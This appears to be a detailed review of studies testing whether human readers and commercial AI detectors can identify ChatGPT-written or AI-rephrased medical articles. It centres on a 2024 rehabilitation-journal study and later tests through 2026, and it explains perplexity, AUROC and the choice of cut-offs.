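# Humans versus AI detectors at catching AI-generated medical writing: the "great detectives" study and later tests

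## What the 2024 study asked and how it was done

In *The great detectives*, Liu, Hui and colleagues (2024) tested whether six AI detectors and four human readers, two professors and two students, could tell published rehabilitation articles from versions that ChatGPT had partly written. One detector, Originality.ai, flagged every AI version. The professors recognised 96% and 100% of the AI versions they read, while the students averaged 76%.

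ChatGPT, a chatbot OpenAI released in November 2022, runs on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on large amounts of text that writes by predicting the next word. An AI detector is software that estimates whether an LLM wrote a text. Medical journals had reason to want one, since ChatGPT can write plausible prose that is factually wrong, and nobody can hold a program accountable for an error in a paper. Liu and colleagues, based mainly at the Hong Kong Polytechnic University, published their results in the *International Journal for Educational Integrity* on 20 May 2024, but the AI texts and detectors they tested date from the summer of 2023.

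### How detectors work

Most detectors belong to one of two families, as *Limits of LLM Text Detectors in Education* (2025) sets out. One family relies on the statistics of an existing language model and needs no training examples of its own. Its usual statistic is perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under the model. For a text of N words (strictly, word fragments called tokens),

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

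where p is the probability that the model gives each word after reading the words before it. If every word had a probability of one in ten, the perplexity would be 10; at one in fifty it would be 50. AI-written text tends to score lower than human writing, because an LLM mostly picks words that it rates as probable, and other language models rate much the same words as probable. *Detecting the Machine* (2026), a benchmark of detectors, puts this agreement down to training data: GPT-2, an old OpenAI model that often supplies the probabilities, learned from some of the same material as its successors.

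Perplexity alone is unreliable. *DACTYL* (2025) gives the example of GPT-4 writing a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The two words rarely occur together, so the perplexity rises and the passage can pass for human. Binoculars, a perplexity-based detector, corrects for unusual subjects by dividing the logarithm of the perplexity by the cross-perplexity, which measures how improbable one model's predictions are under another model. A strange prompt raises both numbers, so their ratio should stay about the same.

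The other kind of detector is a trained classifier. Developers train a model to tell human and AI writing apart using labeled examples of each, often by adapting a small language model such as RoBERTa. The GPT-2 Output Detector, one of the six detectors in the 2024 study, is of this kind.

Rewording may defeat either kind of detector. A paraphrasing tool replaces likely words with less likely ones, which raises perplexity and makes the text less like the examples a classifier was trained on. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) reports that earlier researchers had reduced detectors to near-chance performance with paraphrase and synonyms, but that in its own experiments with the Mistral model, rewriting often strengthened the AI signal by making the vocabulary more varied. Shportko and Verbitsky (2026), in *Paraphrasing Attack Resilience of Various AI-Generated Text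 Detection Methods*, found that the best-performing combinations of methods, which included Binoculars, also lost the most performance under paraphrase. A detector's good score on raw ChatGPT output is therefore weak evidence of how well it will do on reworded text.

### Sensitivity, false positives and AUROC

Suppose a detector scores each text from 0 to 100, and a higher score means an LLM is more likely to have written it. Five AI texts score 95, 80, 70, 60 and 30, and five human texts score 65, 40, 20, 10 and 5. With a cut-off of 50, the detector flags four of the five AI texts, so its sensitivity (the share of AI texts it flags) is 80%. It also flags the human text that scored 65, so its false positive rate (the share of human texts it flags) is 20%. Its specificity is 100% minus that rate, or 80%. With a cut-off of 67, the detector would no longer flag that human text, but it would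 also miss a second AI text, and its sensitivity would drop to 60%.

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a cut-off. It is the chance that a random AI text scores higher than a random human text. The ten texts above make 25 pairs, and the AI text has the higher score in 22 of them, so the AUROC is 0.88. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Perplexity is lower for AI text, so its ranking has to be reversed before the AUROC is computed. Otherwise, a perplexity score that works well gets an AUROC below 0.5.

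"Accuracy" ordinarily means the share of all texts, human and AI, that receive the right label, so it depends on the mix of texts. When Liu and colleagues report a detector's accuracy on AI articles, they mean its sensitivity.

### The state of knowledge in 2023

The closest earlier study was *Comparing scientific abstracts generated by ChatGPT to real abstracts* (Gao, Howard and colleagues, 2023). The team took 50 abstracts from five leading medical journals and had the December 2022 version of ChatGPT write an abstract for each title in the journal's style. Four members of the team each read 25 abstracts without knowing which were real. Although they knew some were fake and were on their guard, they caught only 34 of the 50 generated abstracts (68%) and wrongly flagged 7 of the 50 real ones (14%). Results of later reader studies have varied widely, according to *Confidence without consensus*,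 a 2026 urology study.

The GPT-2 Output Detector did better on the same abstracts, with an AUROC of 0.94. At the most favourable cut-off, a score of 1.46%, it had a sensitivity of 86% and a specificity of 94%. Gao and colleagues chose that cut-off using the same abstracts they were testing, which somewhat inflates the result. The detector's scores did not differ significantly between the fakes that the readers caught and those they missed. The readers and the detector seem to have relied on different cues, so an editor might gain something from using both.

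Detectors in general had a poorer record. In *Testing of detection tools for AI-generated text*, Weber-Wulff, Anohina-Naumeca and colleagues (2023) tested 14 of them on 54 documents between March and May 2023. Nine researchers supplied six documents each: one written in English, one written in another language and machine-translated, two straight from ChatGPT, one from ChatGPT edited by hand, and one from ChatGPT reworded by the paraphrasing tool QuillBot. No detector reached 80% accuracy when uncertain verdicts were counted as wrong. Turnitin, the plagiarism checker that many universities use, scored highest at 76%, and only 81% on a looser count that accepts uncertain verdicts. Content at Scale identified none of the 36 AI documents as AI-written but still scored 33%, because a third of the documents were written by humans.

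Across all the tools, accuracy fell from 96% on human English texts to 74% on unaltered ChatGPT output, 42% on output edited by hand and 26% on output paraphrased with QuillBot. Most tools rarely flagged human writing as AI-generated, and eight of the fourteen never did, but GPTZero flagged half of the 18 human documents. Weber-Wulff and colleagues concluded that nobody should use such tools as evidence of misconduct. Their sample was small, with nine paraphrased documents, and most of it was not medical. They tested five of the six detectors in the 2024 study, all but Originality.ai.

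Liu and colleagues cite a 2023 comparison by W. H. Walters in which Originality.ai and Turnitin separated AI essays from human ones very well, and they wanted to know whether the detectors would do as well on medical articles after paraphrasing. They also found the test by Gao and colleagues too limited to guide a journal's policy, because the readers saw only abstracts and gave a yes or no without reasons. The second criticism is a little unfair, since those readers could add free comments, though they had no common list of reasons to choose from. The new study aimed to compare detectors with readers of different research training and to find out what reasons the readers had for their decisions.

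### Fifty articles and their doubles

In June 2023 a researcher searched PubMed, the main index of medical literature, for English-language articles on rehabilitation, exercise therapy, physical therapy and self-care. Eligible articles were published between June 2013 and June 2023 in *Nature*, *The Lancet*, *JAMA* or the *BMJ*. The team chose 50 by judgement rather than at random: 19 on muscles and joints, 12 on neurology, 11 on the heart and lungs, and 8 on children.

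The description "four high-impact journals" oversells the sample of original articles. The paper's supplementary *Appendix 1* lists 28 articles under *JAMA*, 18 under the *BMJ*, and two each under *The Lancet* and *Nature*. But the two "Nature" articles, *Effects of 8-week sensory electrical stimulation combined with motor training* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2018) and *Efficacy and Safety of Very Early Mobilization in Patients with Acute Stroke* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2017), appeared in *Scientific Reports*, a much larger journal from the same publisher. At least one of the "JAMA" articles, *Efficacy of Therapeutic Aquatic Exercise vs Physical Therapy Modalities* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2022), appeared in *JAMA Network Open*. Two titles also occur twice in the list, so the number of different articles may be 48. None of this spoils the experiment, since the originals are still edited,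 peer-reviewed prose.

Humans may not have written all the originals, since nine of the listed articles carry dates after ChatGPT's release. Liu and colleagues compared the originals from before and after November 2022 and found no significant difference in the detectors' scores or the readers' verdicts, but they concede that this cannot rule out some AI help. With so few late articles, the comparison could only have picked up heavy use. Publication lags are more reassuring, because a paper that appeared in early 2023 was probably mostly written before ChatGPT existed.

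In July 2023 the team made the doubles with GPT-3.5-Turbo, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT at the time. They first told it to consider itself an academic writer. For the introduction, they gave it the topic and asked for a "convincing scientific introduction" with citations. For the discussion, they pasted in the real methods and results and asked for a critical discussion, also with citations. For the conclusion, they asked it to summarise that discussion with reference to the original title. Each double combined these machine-written sections with the real methods and results. This is a more realistic forgery than the one in the abstract study, where ChatGPT also had to invent the data, because a researcher who had real results but didn't want to write them up would work in much the same way.

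The team then ran the three machine-written sections of every double through Wordtune, an AI writing assistant from AI21 Labs. This gave them 50 AI-rephrased articles alongside the 50 plain ChatGPT ones. The paper describes no editing by hand. An author who wanted to hide the use of ChatGPT would probably change a few things personally, and the experiment does not cover that case.

### The detectors' task

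In August 2023 the team ran all 150 articles through six detectors. Originality.ai and Turnitin's AI detector were paid, while ZeroGPT, GPTZero, Content at Scale and the GPT-2 Output Detector were free. The team tested only the introduction, discussion and conclusion of each article, leaving out the methods and results. Because the GPT-2 Output Detector accepts no more than 510 tokens at a time, they split each article into pieces and averaged the scores.

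GPTZero returned a perplexity score and a one-sentence verdict. The other five gave an AI score, a percentage that expresses confidence, not the share of the text that an LLM wrote. *Appendix 1* shows how the team sorted these answers into AI, uncertain and human. With Originality.ai and Turnitin, 60% or more counted as AI and 40 to 59% as uncertain. With the GPT-2 Output Detector, 10% or more counted as AI, and lower scores counted as uncertain if they were above the old cut-off of 1.46%. The scheme for Content at Scale is hard to defend because a text rated 60 to 79% human counted as AI, while one rated 45 to 59% human, which is more suspect, counted only as uncertain.

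How a study classifies a detector's answers affects the error rates it reports. GPTZero, for example, often reports that a text "may include parts written by AI". The 2024 team counted this answer as uncertain, whereas Weber-Wulff and colleagues counted it as a partial accusation because they thought a typical teacher would act on it. The two studies' error rates for the same tool are therefore not directly comparable.

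### The readers' task

The four readers, two college students and two professors, all had a background in physiotherapy. Each judged 100 texts, made up of the originals and the AI-rephrased articles. They did not see the unaltered ChatGPT versions, because the team expected the rephrased ones to be harder to spot, so the study has no human score for unaltered ChatGPT text.

Each original and its AI-rephrased version had the same title, methods and results, so a reader who saw both in one sitting could have compared them. A researcher therefore split each pair between two folders, tossing a coin to decide which version went into Folder 1. The readers finished Folder 1, then waited at least seven days before opening Folder 2. The wait lowers the risk of recall, but a reader who remembered a title and had worked out the pairing could still infer the second verdict from the first.

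The human readers also saw more of each article than the detectors, which were given only the sections whose authorship was in question. The readers had the whole article, including its genuine methods and results, so they could check whether the discussion fitted the data. However, this also meant that part of every AI-rephrased article they read had been written by humans.

For each article, readers filled in an online form. They chose between "human-written" and "AI-rephrased", with no "unsure" option, and then gave their main reason: coherence, creativity, grammatical errors, vocabulary diversity, use of evidence, or something else in their own words. The team had explained each term beforehand; coherence, for example, meant that ideas were grouped and ordered logically. The team asked for three reasons, but the form required only one. The form also recorded how long each decision took.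 The median was 5 minutes and 45 seconds, far less than a referee would normally spend on a manuscript.

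## What the detectors and the readers got right and wrong

### The detectors' verdicts

Originality.ai flagged all 100 AI texts and none of the 50 originals. Liu and colleagues do not give the detector's false positive rate in the text of their article, but their supplementary file, *Appendix 1*, has every detector's verdicts on all 150 articles. The table shows these verdicts as percentages of the 50 articles in each group.

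| Detector | ChatGPT-generated: called AI | AI-rephrased: called AI | Originals: called AI | Originals: uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originality.ai | 100% | 100% | 0% | 10% |
| ZeroGPT | 96% | 88% | 4% | 12% |
| GPT-2 Output Detector | 94% | 76% | 0% | 2% |
| Turnitin | 94% | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| GPTZero | 70% | 20% | 6% | 16% |
| Content at Scale | 52% | 48% | 28% | 6% |

Liu and colleagues report that GPTZero misclassified 22% of the originals, which differs from the figure in the table. They seem to have added the eight originals it was uncertain about to the three it called AI. But their 70% for ChatGPT-generated articles leaves out 13 uncertain verdicts, so uncertain verdicts counted as flags on human text but not on ChatGPT's. If they count as flags throughout, GPTZero caught 96% of both kinds of AI text, with a false positive rate of 22%. If they don't, it caught 70% of the ChatGPT-generated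 articles and 20% of the AI-rephrased ones, with a false positive rate of 6%. The published 28% for Content at Scale excludes uncertain verdicts, so it is not comparable with GPTZero's 22%.

Content at Scale did badly however its scores were read. Thirteen of its 14 false alarms came from texts it rated 60 to 79% human, a range the team counted as AI. Counting that range as human would have left one false alarm, but the detector would then have caught only 9 of the 50 ChatGPT-generated articles.

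The GPT-2 Output Detector did better than its age would suggest. Liu and colleagues report that it caught 96% of ChatGPT-generated articles and 82% of AI-rephrased ones, and flagged one original, using the 1.46% cut-off that Gao and colleagues had derived from their abstracts. This is the only cut-off in the study that came from one set of texts and then worked on another, and it did slightly better on the new texts.

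Wordtune's rewording lowered the average AI score from every detector that gave one, except Originality.ai, whose average stayed at about 99. ZeroGPT's average fell from 89 to 80, Turnitin's from 91 to 47 and the GPT-2 Output Detector's from 81 to 40. Wordtune is itself an AI writing tool, so the reworded articles were still machine-written, and a detector that recognises AI prose in general should still flag them.

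### Turnitin's 30%

Turnitin's result on AI-rephrased articles is the most striking failure in the study, and much of it is due to the cut-off. Of the 50 rephrased articles, 15 reached the 60% score the team required to count an article as AI-generated. Another 15 fell in the uncertain band, and 18 scored above zero but below 40%, so they were counted as human. Only two scored zero, whereas all 50 originals did.

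Turnitin's *How should I review the AI Writing report?* defines the percentage as the share of qualifying text that an LLM probably wrote, and THE Journal's *Turnitin AI Detector Analyzed 38M Submissions in its First 6 Weeks* (2023) described it the same way shortly before the test. The team instead treated the score as a measure of confidence, for which a 60% cut-off might make sense. But the median score for the AI-rephrased articles, 42%, means that Turnitin attributed about two-fifths of the text to a machine, and few editors would classify such a manuscript as human-written.

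In May 2023 Turnitin began putting an asterisk beside any score under 20%, because false positives were more common there. A 20% cut-off would therefore have been a natural choice. It would have caught about three-quarters of the AI-rephrased articles or more, since the lower quartile of their scores was 28%. Flagging every score above zero would have caught 96% of them with no false positives. That rule was chosen after seeing the results, so it would probably do worse on new texts, but the scores did separate the rephrased articles from the originals. Counting ties as half, the scores give an AUROC of 0.99 for all the AI texts against the originals, about the same as ZeroGPT's.

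Wordtune weakened Turnitin's signal but did not remove it. Liu and colleagues warn teachers that students could evade Turnitin with a rewording tool, which holds for a teacher who ignores scores below 60%. The warning may also be out of date, since Turnitin's current guide says the score covers text that a paraphrasing tool has probably altered.

The same company's plagiarism check was no substitute for AI detection. It matched 99% of the text in the original articles to existing sources, as it should for published articles, but only 39% of the text in the ChatGPT-generated articles and 23% in the AI-rephrased ones.

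### What fifty articles can show

A perfect score on 50 articles does not establish a perfect detector. If a detector's true sensitivity is p, its chance of catching 50 independent texts in a row is p multiplied by itself 50 times. For a sensitivity of 92.9%,

$$0.929^{50} \approx 0.025$$

A detector that misses one AI text in 14 would still catch all 50 about once in 40 tries. That is the usual cutoff for a 95% confidence interval, so a score of 100% is compatible with a true sensitivity as low as about 93%. By the same arithmetic, no false alarms in 50 originals is compatible with a true false positive rate as high as about 7%. This applies to both Turnitin and Originality.ai, since neither flagged any originals.

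Pooling the two sets of AI texts into 100 would make the interval misleadingly narrow, because the AI-rephrased articles are rewordings of the ChatGPT-generated ones, and a detector that catches one version will tend to catch the other. The interval also accounts only for chance in which texts were sampled. The team picked the articles by judgement, from a single field, and produced the AI versions with one model and one set of prompts, so we can't calculate from these 50 how a detector would do on a different model's prose.

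"Accuracy" in the sense of sensitivity can also mislead, because a program that called every text AI would score 100%. Originality.ai's detector did distinguish the two groups, giving every AI text a score of at least 60% and every original a score below 60%, so its AUROC on this sample is 1. But the company's *AI Detection Accuracy Studies*, a table of results from outside research, lists 100% under "accuracy" for this study and doesn't mention the five originals that the detector was unsure about.

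Liu and colleagues recommend a cut-off of 42.45% for ZeroGPT, at which it had a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 92%. They chose the cut-off that worked best on the same 150 articles they used to measure its accuracy, so it reflects chance features of the sample as well as any real difference between human and AI prose. Using its own verbal labels, ZeroGPT caught 92 of the 100 AI texts and flagged two originals, while with the tuned cut-off it caught 98 and flagged four.

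In *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024) measured how much this practice can exaggerate a test's accuracy. They drew thousands of small simulated studies from the records of 44,503 people. When they picked the best cut-off for each study of 100 people from that study's own data, sensitivity was overstated by 6.4 percentage points on average. The exaggeration for ZeroGPT is probably smaller, because it was tested on 100 AI texts, whereas each simulated study had only about ten people with major depression. ZeroGPT's AUROC of 0.98, which needs no cut-off, also suggests that it separated the groups well. But the recommendation to use 42.45% lacks support, at least until someone tests it on new articles.

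### GPTZero and perplexity

Liu and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.312 for GPTZero's perplexity scores, called this worse than chance, and questioned whether perplexity is a sound basis for detectors. But they also report that both kinds of AI text had significantly lower perplexity than the originals, which is the predicted direction, so the score cannot be worse than guessing. The median perplexity was 502 for the originals, 135 for the ChatGPT-generated articles and 127 for the AI-rephrased ones.

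The likely explanation is that they did not reverse the ranking, which a perplexity score requires. Reversing it gives

$$1 - 0.312 = 0.688$$

Liu and colleagues do not report this value, but it can be inferred fairly safely from their numbers. MedCalc, a statistics program, automatically reverses the decision rule when an AUROC falls below 0.5. Liu and colleagues used SPSS, where the user has to choose which direction counts as positive, according to *ROC Curves*, IBM's manual page for their version. Choosing the wrong direction is common enough that IBM has a support page about it, *ROC curve appears under diagonal reference line*. The user in that example got 0.260 after accepting the default, which counts larger scores as positive.

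An AUROC of 0.688 is better than guessing but still poor. The middle half of the originals had perplexities from 121 to 710, and the middle half of the ChatGPT-generated articles from 31 to 526, so no cut-off could separate them cleanly. Rewording barely changed the perplexity scores but cut the number of articles that GPTZero classified as AI-generated from 35 to 10, so its verdicts must also have depended on something other than perplexity. The study shows that one company's perplexity score was weak evidence of AI authorship in 2023, but it gives no reason to think that AI-generated text tends to have higher perplexity than human writing.

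### The readers' verdicts

Liu and colleagues tabulate each reader's decisions on the 50 AI-rephrased articles and the 50 originals, which gives more detail than the averages in their abstract.

| Reader | AI-rephrased articles caught | Originals wrongly flagged | Correct decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student 1 | 31 (62%) | 10 (20%) | 71 |
| Student 2 | 45 (90%) | 14 (28%) | 81 |
| Professor 1 | 50 (100%) | 6 (12%) | 94 |
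| Professor 2 | 48 (96%) | 6 (12%) | 92 |

The two professors made a total of 100 decisions on AI-rephrased articles and got two wrong. Their other 12 errors were false alarms. Professors who read like these two would miss very little AI text, but they would suspect about one honest author in eight. The students missed 24 out of 100 AI texts and also raised 24 false alarms.

The two students' sensitivity averaged 76%, but student 1 caught 62% of the AI articles and student 2 caught 90%. Student 2's result was closer to the second professor's 96% than to student 1's, and the three-article gap between student 2 and that professor could easily be luck. The students differed partly because student 2 suspected AI more readily, labeling 59 of the 100 texts as AI while student 1 labeled 41. With only two people in each group, the study cannot establish that research training made the professors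 better, though that is plausible.

The time readers spent on each article did not explain their results. The professor who caught every AI article seems to have been the fastest of the four readers, with a median of three and a half minutes per article, while the other professor was the slowest, at almost nine. Of the two students, the slower one did better.

Readers gave up to three reasons for each AI-rephrased article they identified. Incoherence made up 34% of all the reasons, grammatical errors 20%, weak evidence 16%, limited vocabulary 12%, and lack of creativity and misused abbreviations about 6% each. These are shares of reasons, so they do not mean that a third of the articles were incoherent.

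The grammatical errors are surprising because language models rarely make them. Liu and colleagues take them as a sign that ChatGPT may not write as correctly as people assume, but Wordtune is at least as likely to have caused them. The team told the readers that grammatical errors included mistakes in word choice, and a tool that swaps words for near-synonyms will produce those, especially in technical prose. No reader saw the articles before Wordtune reworded them, so the study doesn't show which program introduced the errors.

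The professors also noticed fabricated data in two of the AI-rephrased articles, and neither student did. The methods and results were genuine, so the fabricated data were presumably in the sections that ChatGPT wrote. Catching false data is more valuable than identifying the author, because false data in a medical paper do harm whoever wrote them. But the professors caught them in only two articles, and the study did not count how many others contained fabricated data that all four readers missed.

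The two professors agreed closely on their verdicts but not on their main reasons for them. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for complete agreement, was 0.82 for the verdicts and 0.21 for the main reasons. Liu and colleagues hope that the readers' reasons can guide future reviewers, but these reasons do not yet provide a checklist, because the two experts seldom named the same fault in the same article.

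The readers' reasons are also poor signs of AI use because they are all complaints about quality. Two or more readers wrongly flagged 12 of the 50 originals, mostly because they found them incoherent or thought the vocabulary limited. The professors suspected 12% of a set of published articles that had already passed peer review and editing, which casts doubt on Liu and colleagues' assurance that experienced reviewers are unlikely to suspect a logical, well-supported and thorough manuscript. Ordinary submissions are rougher, so readers who go by these signs would probably flag more of them.

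### People against software

The AI-rephrased articles and the originals were the only texts that both the detectors and the readers judged. On these, Originality.ai made 100 correct decisions out of 100 if its uncertain verdicts count as "not flagged". By the same rule, ZeroGPT made 92, the GPT-2 Output Detector 88, Turnitin 65, Content at Scale 60 and GPTZero 57. The professors, with 94 and 92, equalled or beat every detector except Originality.ai, and the students, with 81 and 71, beat three of the six. With a lower cut-off, however, Turnitin would score higher than both professors.

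Originality.ai's summary of the research, *2024 Study on Large Language Model-Generated Text in Medical Writing*, simplifies the results under the heading "Human reviewers were less accurate". It cites the students' sensitivity and the professors' false positive rate in support, but leaves out the professors' sensitivity of 96% and 100%. An industrial safety trust, not Originality.ai, funded the study, and Liu and colleagues declare no conflicts of interest.

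Even Originality.ai's lead over the professors is less secure than it looks. They caught AI-rephrased articles equally well, as far as a sample of 50 texts can show, but the software raised no false alarms and each professor raised six. However, Originality.ai could give a middling score, and did so for five originals, while the readers had to choose one answer or the other. Counting those five as false alarms would give the software five, against six for each professor. An "unsure" option might also have spared the professors some of theirs.

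The readers and the detectors made different mistakes. Both professors flagged the same three originals, and Originality.ai and ZeroGPT cleared all three. That is some reason to use people and software together, though three articles are weak evidence for a policy.

Other differences in the set-up make it impossible to rank people and software precisely. Only the readers could check a discussion against the genuine methods and results. The detectors may also have had an advantage, because the originals were already public and a classifier trained on published articles might have had some of them in its training data as examples of human writing. It would not have this advantage with a new manuscript.

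The difference between the texts matters more than any of this, because the human articles were edited work by specialists and the AI articles were reworded GPT-3.5 output. Readers could do well by telling good academic prose from bad. Liu and colleagues recognise part of this problem in calling for tests of newer models, but they also conclude that established peer review can effectively limit the risk of publishing AI-generated articles. Results from two professors who knew they were looking for AI text, and who faced a weak model, cannot support that conclusion. A referee normally reads a manuscript for its science and has no reason to expect half of all submissions to be machine-written.

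Liu and colleagues also concede that they had few readers, that the two students were inconsistent with each other, and that the articles came from one discipline. They cannot rule out that an author used ChatGPT for one of the later originals. If so, a reader or detector that flagged that article was partly right, and the actual false positive rates would be slightly lower than reported.

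## Later tests of human readers

In later tests, medical readers have mostly done far worse than the two professors, who caught 96% and 100% of the AI-rephrased articles and wrongly flagged 12% of the originals. Only one group came close, in 2023, and it judged GPT-3.5 text under easier conditions.

### Urologists and the models of 2026

The most recent test, *Confidence without consensus*, appeared in October 2026. Sholem Hack and colleagues gave the body of each of 15 urology papers from 2025 and 2026 to three chatbots: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each chatbot wrote an abstract for every paper, with instructions to use only the figures in the paper. Eight urologists, seven of them still residents, then read all 60 abstracts (15 human, 45 AI) and labelled each one human, AI or unsure.

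Excluding the few "unsure" answers, the readers correctly identified 49.3% of the AI abstracts and 62.4% of the human ones. They labelled the other 37.6% of the human abstracts as AI, so they were only a little more likely to suspect AI when it had written the text. They labelled 40.0% of Claude's abstracts as AI, which is close to the rate for human abstracts. They did somewhat better with Gemini (50.9%) and GPT-5.5 (56.8%). The GPT-5.5 abstracts contained about 66 numerical values each, roughly twice as many as the others, and Hack's team suspects that this density made the text seem mechanical.

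Even this modest performance may overstate the readers' ability to tell human from AI writing. The human abstracts ranged from 135 to 572 words and the AI ones only from 241 to 377, so readers could have recognized unusually short or long abstracts as human by their length alone.

The urologists also could not tell when they were right. They were correct in 61% of the verdicts they felt surest about, 50% at the next level of confidence, and six of the nine in which they had no confidence. They agreed with one another no more than chance would predict. Their Fleiss' kappa, a relative of Cohen's kappa for larger groups, was −0.009, whereas the two professors in the 2024 study had reached 0.82 on Cohen's measure. Pooling several referees' opinions would help a journal only if the referees were picking up some common signal, and these eight apparently weren't.

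Estimates from only eight readers are unstable. When Hack's team excluded one reviewer who had often answered "unsure", the comparisons of GPT-5.5 and Gemini abstracts with human ones became statistically significant. Only the result for Claude was the same with and without that reviewer.

It also has some support from *Clarity Without Credibility?*, a 2026 otolaryngology (ear, nose and throat) study. According to *Confidence without consensus*, twenty clinicians judged abstracts by humans and four LLMs, and were right 44.7% of the time. Claude was again among the models they most often took for human, while Grok was by far the easiest to spot. Unlike the urologists, these clinicians misjudged human abstracts more often than AI ones. The urology team calls the two studies independent, but Hack is the first author of both and the designs are nearly identical, so a design flaw in one could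 also affect the other.

### Five degrees of AI use

Authors often use an LLM for part of their writing, and the labels "human" and "AI" leave out these mixed cases. *Ability of AI detection tools and humans to accurately identify different forms* (Cheng, Lin and colleagues, 2025) therefore tested five degrees of LLM use, starting with none. The original texts were the introductions, 500 to 600 words long, of 30 articles from before ChatGPT. The articles came from two journals on healthcare simulation, the training of clinicians in staged scenarios. In spring 2025, GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-3.5, produced four more versions of each introduction: one checked for spelling and punctuation, one edited more heavily for grammar and readability, one written anew from the original's ideas in bullet points, and one written from the title alone.

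Five simulation researchers with no training in detection each read one version of each introduction and placed it in one of the five categories. Three free detectors scored every version from 0 to 100. The table shows the detectors' average scores and the share of texts the readers placed correctly.

| Version | ZeroGPT | Phrasly | Grammarly | Readers correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 6.5 | 5.9 | 1.6 | 17% |
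| Light AI edit | 20.2 | 24.8 | 3.0 | 23% |
| Heavy AI edit | 43.1 | 45.1 | 11.5 | 30% |
| AI, from bullet points | 89.9 | 85.6 | 62.5 | 17% |
| AI, from title | 92.5 | 92.4 | 50.0 | 10% |

Overall, the readers were right 19% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Telling a light edit from a heavy one is hard, but they also failed to tell wholly human text from wholly AI text. Judging by their error counts, they labeled 13 of the 30 human introductions as wholly AI, but only 3 of the 30 that GPT-4o had written from a title. With only five readers, one or two who mistook signs of AI writing for signs of human writing, and vice versa, could account for much of that gap.

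The detectors' scores rose with the amount of AI use, except that Grammarly scored the texts from titles lower than the texts from bullet points. ZeroGPT and Phrasly gave nearly the same scores, with an intraclass correlation of 0.96, where 1 is perfect agreement. Grammarly's correlation with each was only about 0.6, because it scored nearly everything lower. The same kind of text can score 50 on Grammarly and 92 on ZeroGPT, so an editor can't apply one tool's cut-off to another.

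The comparison favours the software somewhat, because the three detectors used had already passed a similar test. The team first tried four detectors on introductions from five other articles and dropped GPTZero, which often labelled the human-written ones as AI. Cheng, Lin and colleagues also report average scores without a cut-off, so their results include no sensitivity or false positive rate to compare with those of the 2024 study.

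### A fabricated manuscript and clinical reports

A referee normally sees a whole paper. In *Artificial intelligence as author*, Öztürk, Karahan and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o invent data on about 1,000 cardiac arrests, analyse the data and write a manuscript of about 1,500 words with 20 references. The researchers pointed out where the draft departed from reporting guidelines, and GPT-4o revised it four times. The researchers then sent the revised manuscript to 14 people who had reviewed or edited for indexed journals.

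Eleven of the 14 readers did not notice that an LLM had written the paper, in which every patient was fictitious. As referees, six would have rejected it, four would have asked for major revisions, and four would have accepted it after minor ones.

According to the paper's methods section, the team told the reviewers beforehand that an AI model might have written the manuscript, although the abstract could leave the impression that they learned of ChatGPT's role only afterwards. The result therefore does not measure how unsuspecting reviewers behave. It is also hard to calculate an error rate from it, because the team used only one manuscript, had no human-written one for comparison, and questioned the reviewers only after they had finished. The three who said they had noticed ChatGPT's role mentioned stock phrasing, a shallow discussion, wrong citations and oddly written percentages.

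Readers have had similar trouble with clinical reports. In *The detectability paradox*, Rouhizadeh, Sandralegar and colleagues (2026) used Phi-4, a Microsoft model that anyone can download, to write English and French medical reports from facts that an LLM had extracted from human-written ones. Four physicians and five medical students each judged 100 reports, half of them by Phi-4. They were right 60% of the time, slightly but significantly better than guessing, and did equally well in both languages.

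A classifier that the team trained for this task scored 98%. Its training set had 1,474 labelled reports in each language, about half of them written by Phi-4, and the test reports came from the same model and procedure. The human readers had not practised on labelled reports. The 98% shows that Phi-4's reports differ consistently from human ones in ways that software can learn, but it does not show how well a detector would do on reports from a model it was not trained on.

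### Earlier results

Results already varied before these newer models were released. In 2024 the journal *Stroke* ran an essay contest, which Silva, Khera and colleagues describe in *Reviewer Experience Detecting and Judging Human Versus Artificial Intelligence Content*. Thirty-eight reviewers from the journal's editorial board read 34 essays on disputed questions in stroke care, 22 by people and 12 by four LLMs. They correctly identified whether a person or an AI wrote an essay 50% of the time. The more persuasive they found an essay, the more likely they were to attribute it to AI.

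Orthopaedic surgeons did worse than that. Makiev, Asimakidou and colleagues (2023), in *A Study on Distinguishing ChatGPT-Generated and Human-Written Orthopaedic Abstracts by Reviewers*, mixed ten published abstracts with eleven that ChatGPT had written in the spring of 2023. Three professors were right 31.7% of the time and three residents 34.9%. According to the paper's table, the professors labelled AI abstracts as AI in 7 of 33 judgments, and human abstracts as AI in 17 of 30. That is too lopsided to be guessing. The professors seem to have noticed a real difference between the two kinds of text and drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

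A seventh reader, a doctor from outside orthopaedics with an interest in statistics, was right 76.2% of the time. This reader took mistakes in presenting statistics as a sign of a human author and flawless statistics as a sign of AI.

The best scores come from Cheng, Tsai and colleagues (2023), in *Comparisons of Quality, Correctness, and Similarity Between ChatGPT-Generated and Human-Written Abstracts*. Their eight experts judged abstracts of 30 basic-research papers and were right 93% of the time. They scored 84% on abstracts with four subheadings, 96% on those with three and 100% on those with none. But the experts had read the full papers first, and the 240 verdicts, one per expert per paper, suggest that they chose between two abstracts of the same study, which is easier than judging one alone. The AI abstracts were also noticeably worse, averaging 4.7 out of 10 for quality against 8.1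 for the originals.

### Why the results differ so much

Seniority made little difference in other tests, although professors seemed to do better than students in the 2024 study. The orthopaedic professors did no better than their residents, and the one fully qualified urologist was right 54.9% of the time, against 52.3% for the urology residents. *Detecting Artificial Intelligence–Generated Versus Human-Written Medical Student Essays* (Doru, Maier and colleagues, 2025) found no significant effect of academic rank or familiarity with the topic among 35 physicians and humanities scholars, who picked the GPT-3.5 essay out of a pair 70% of the time.

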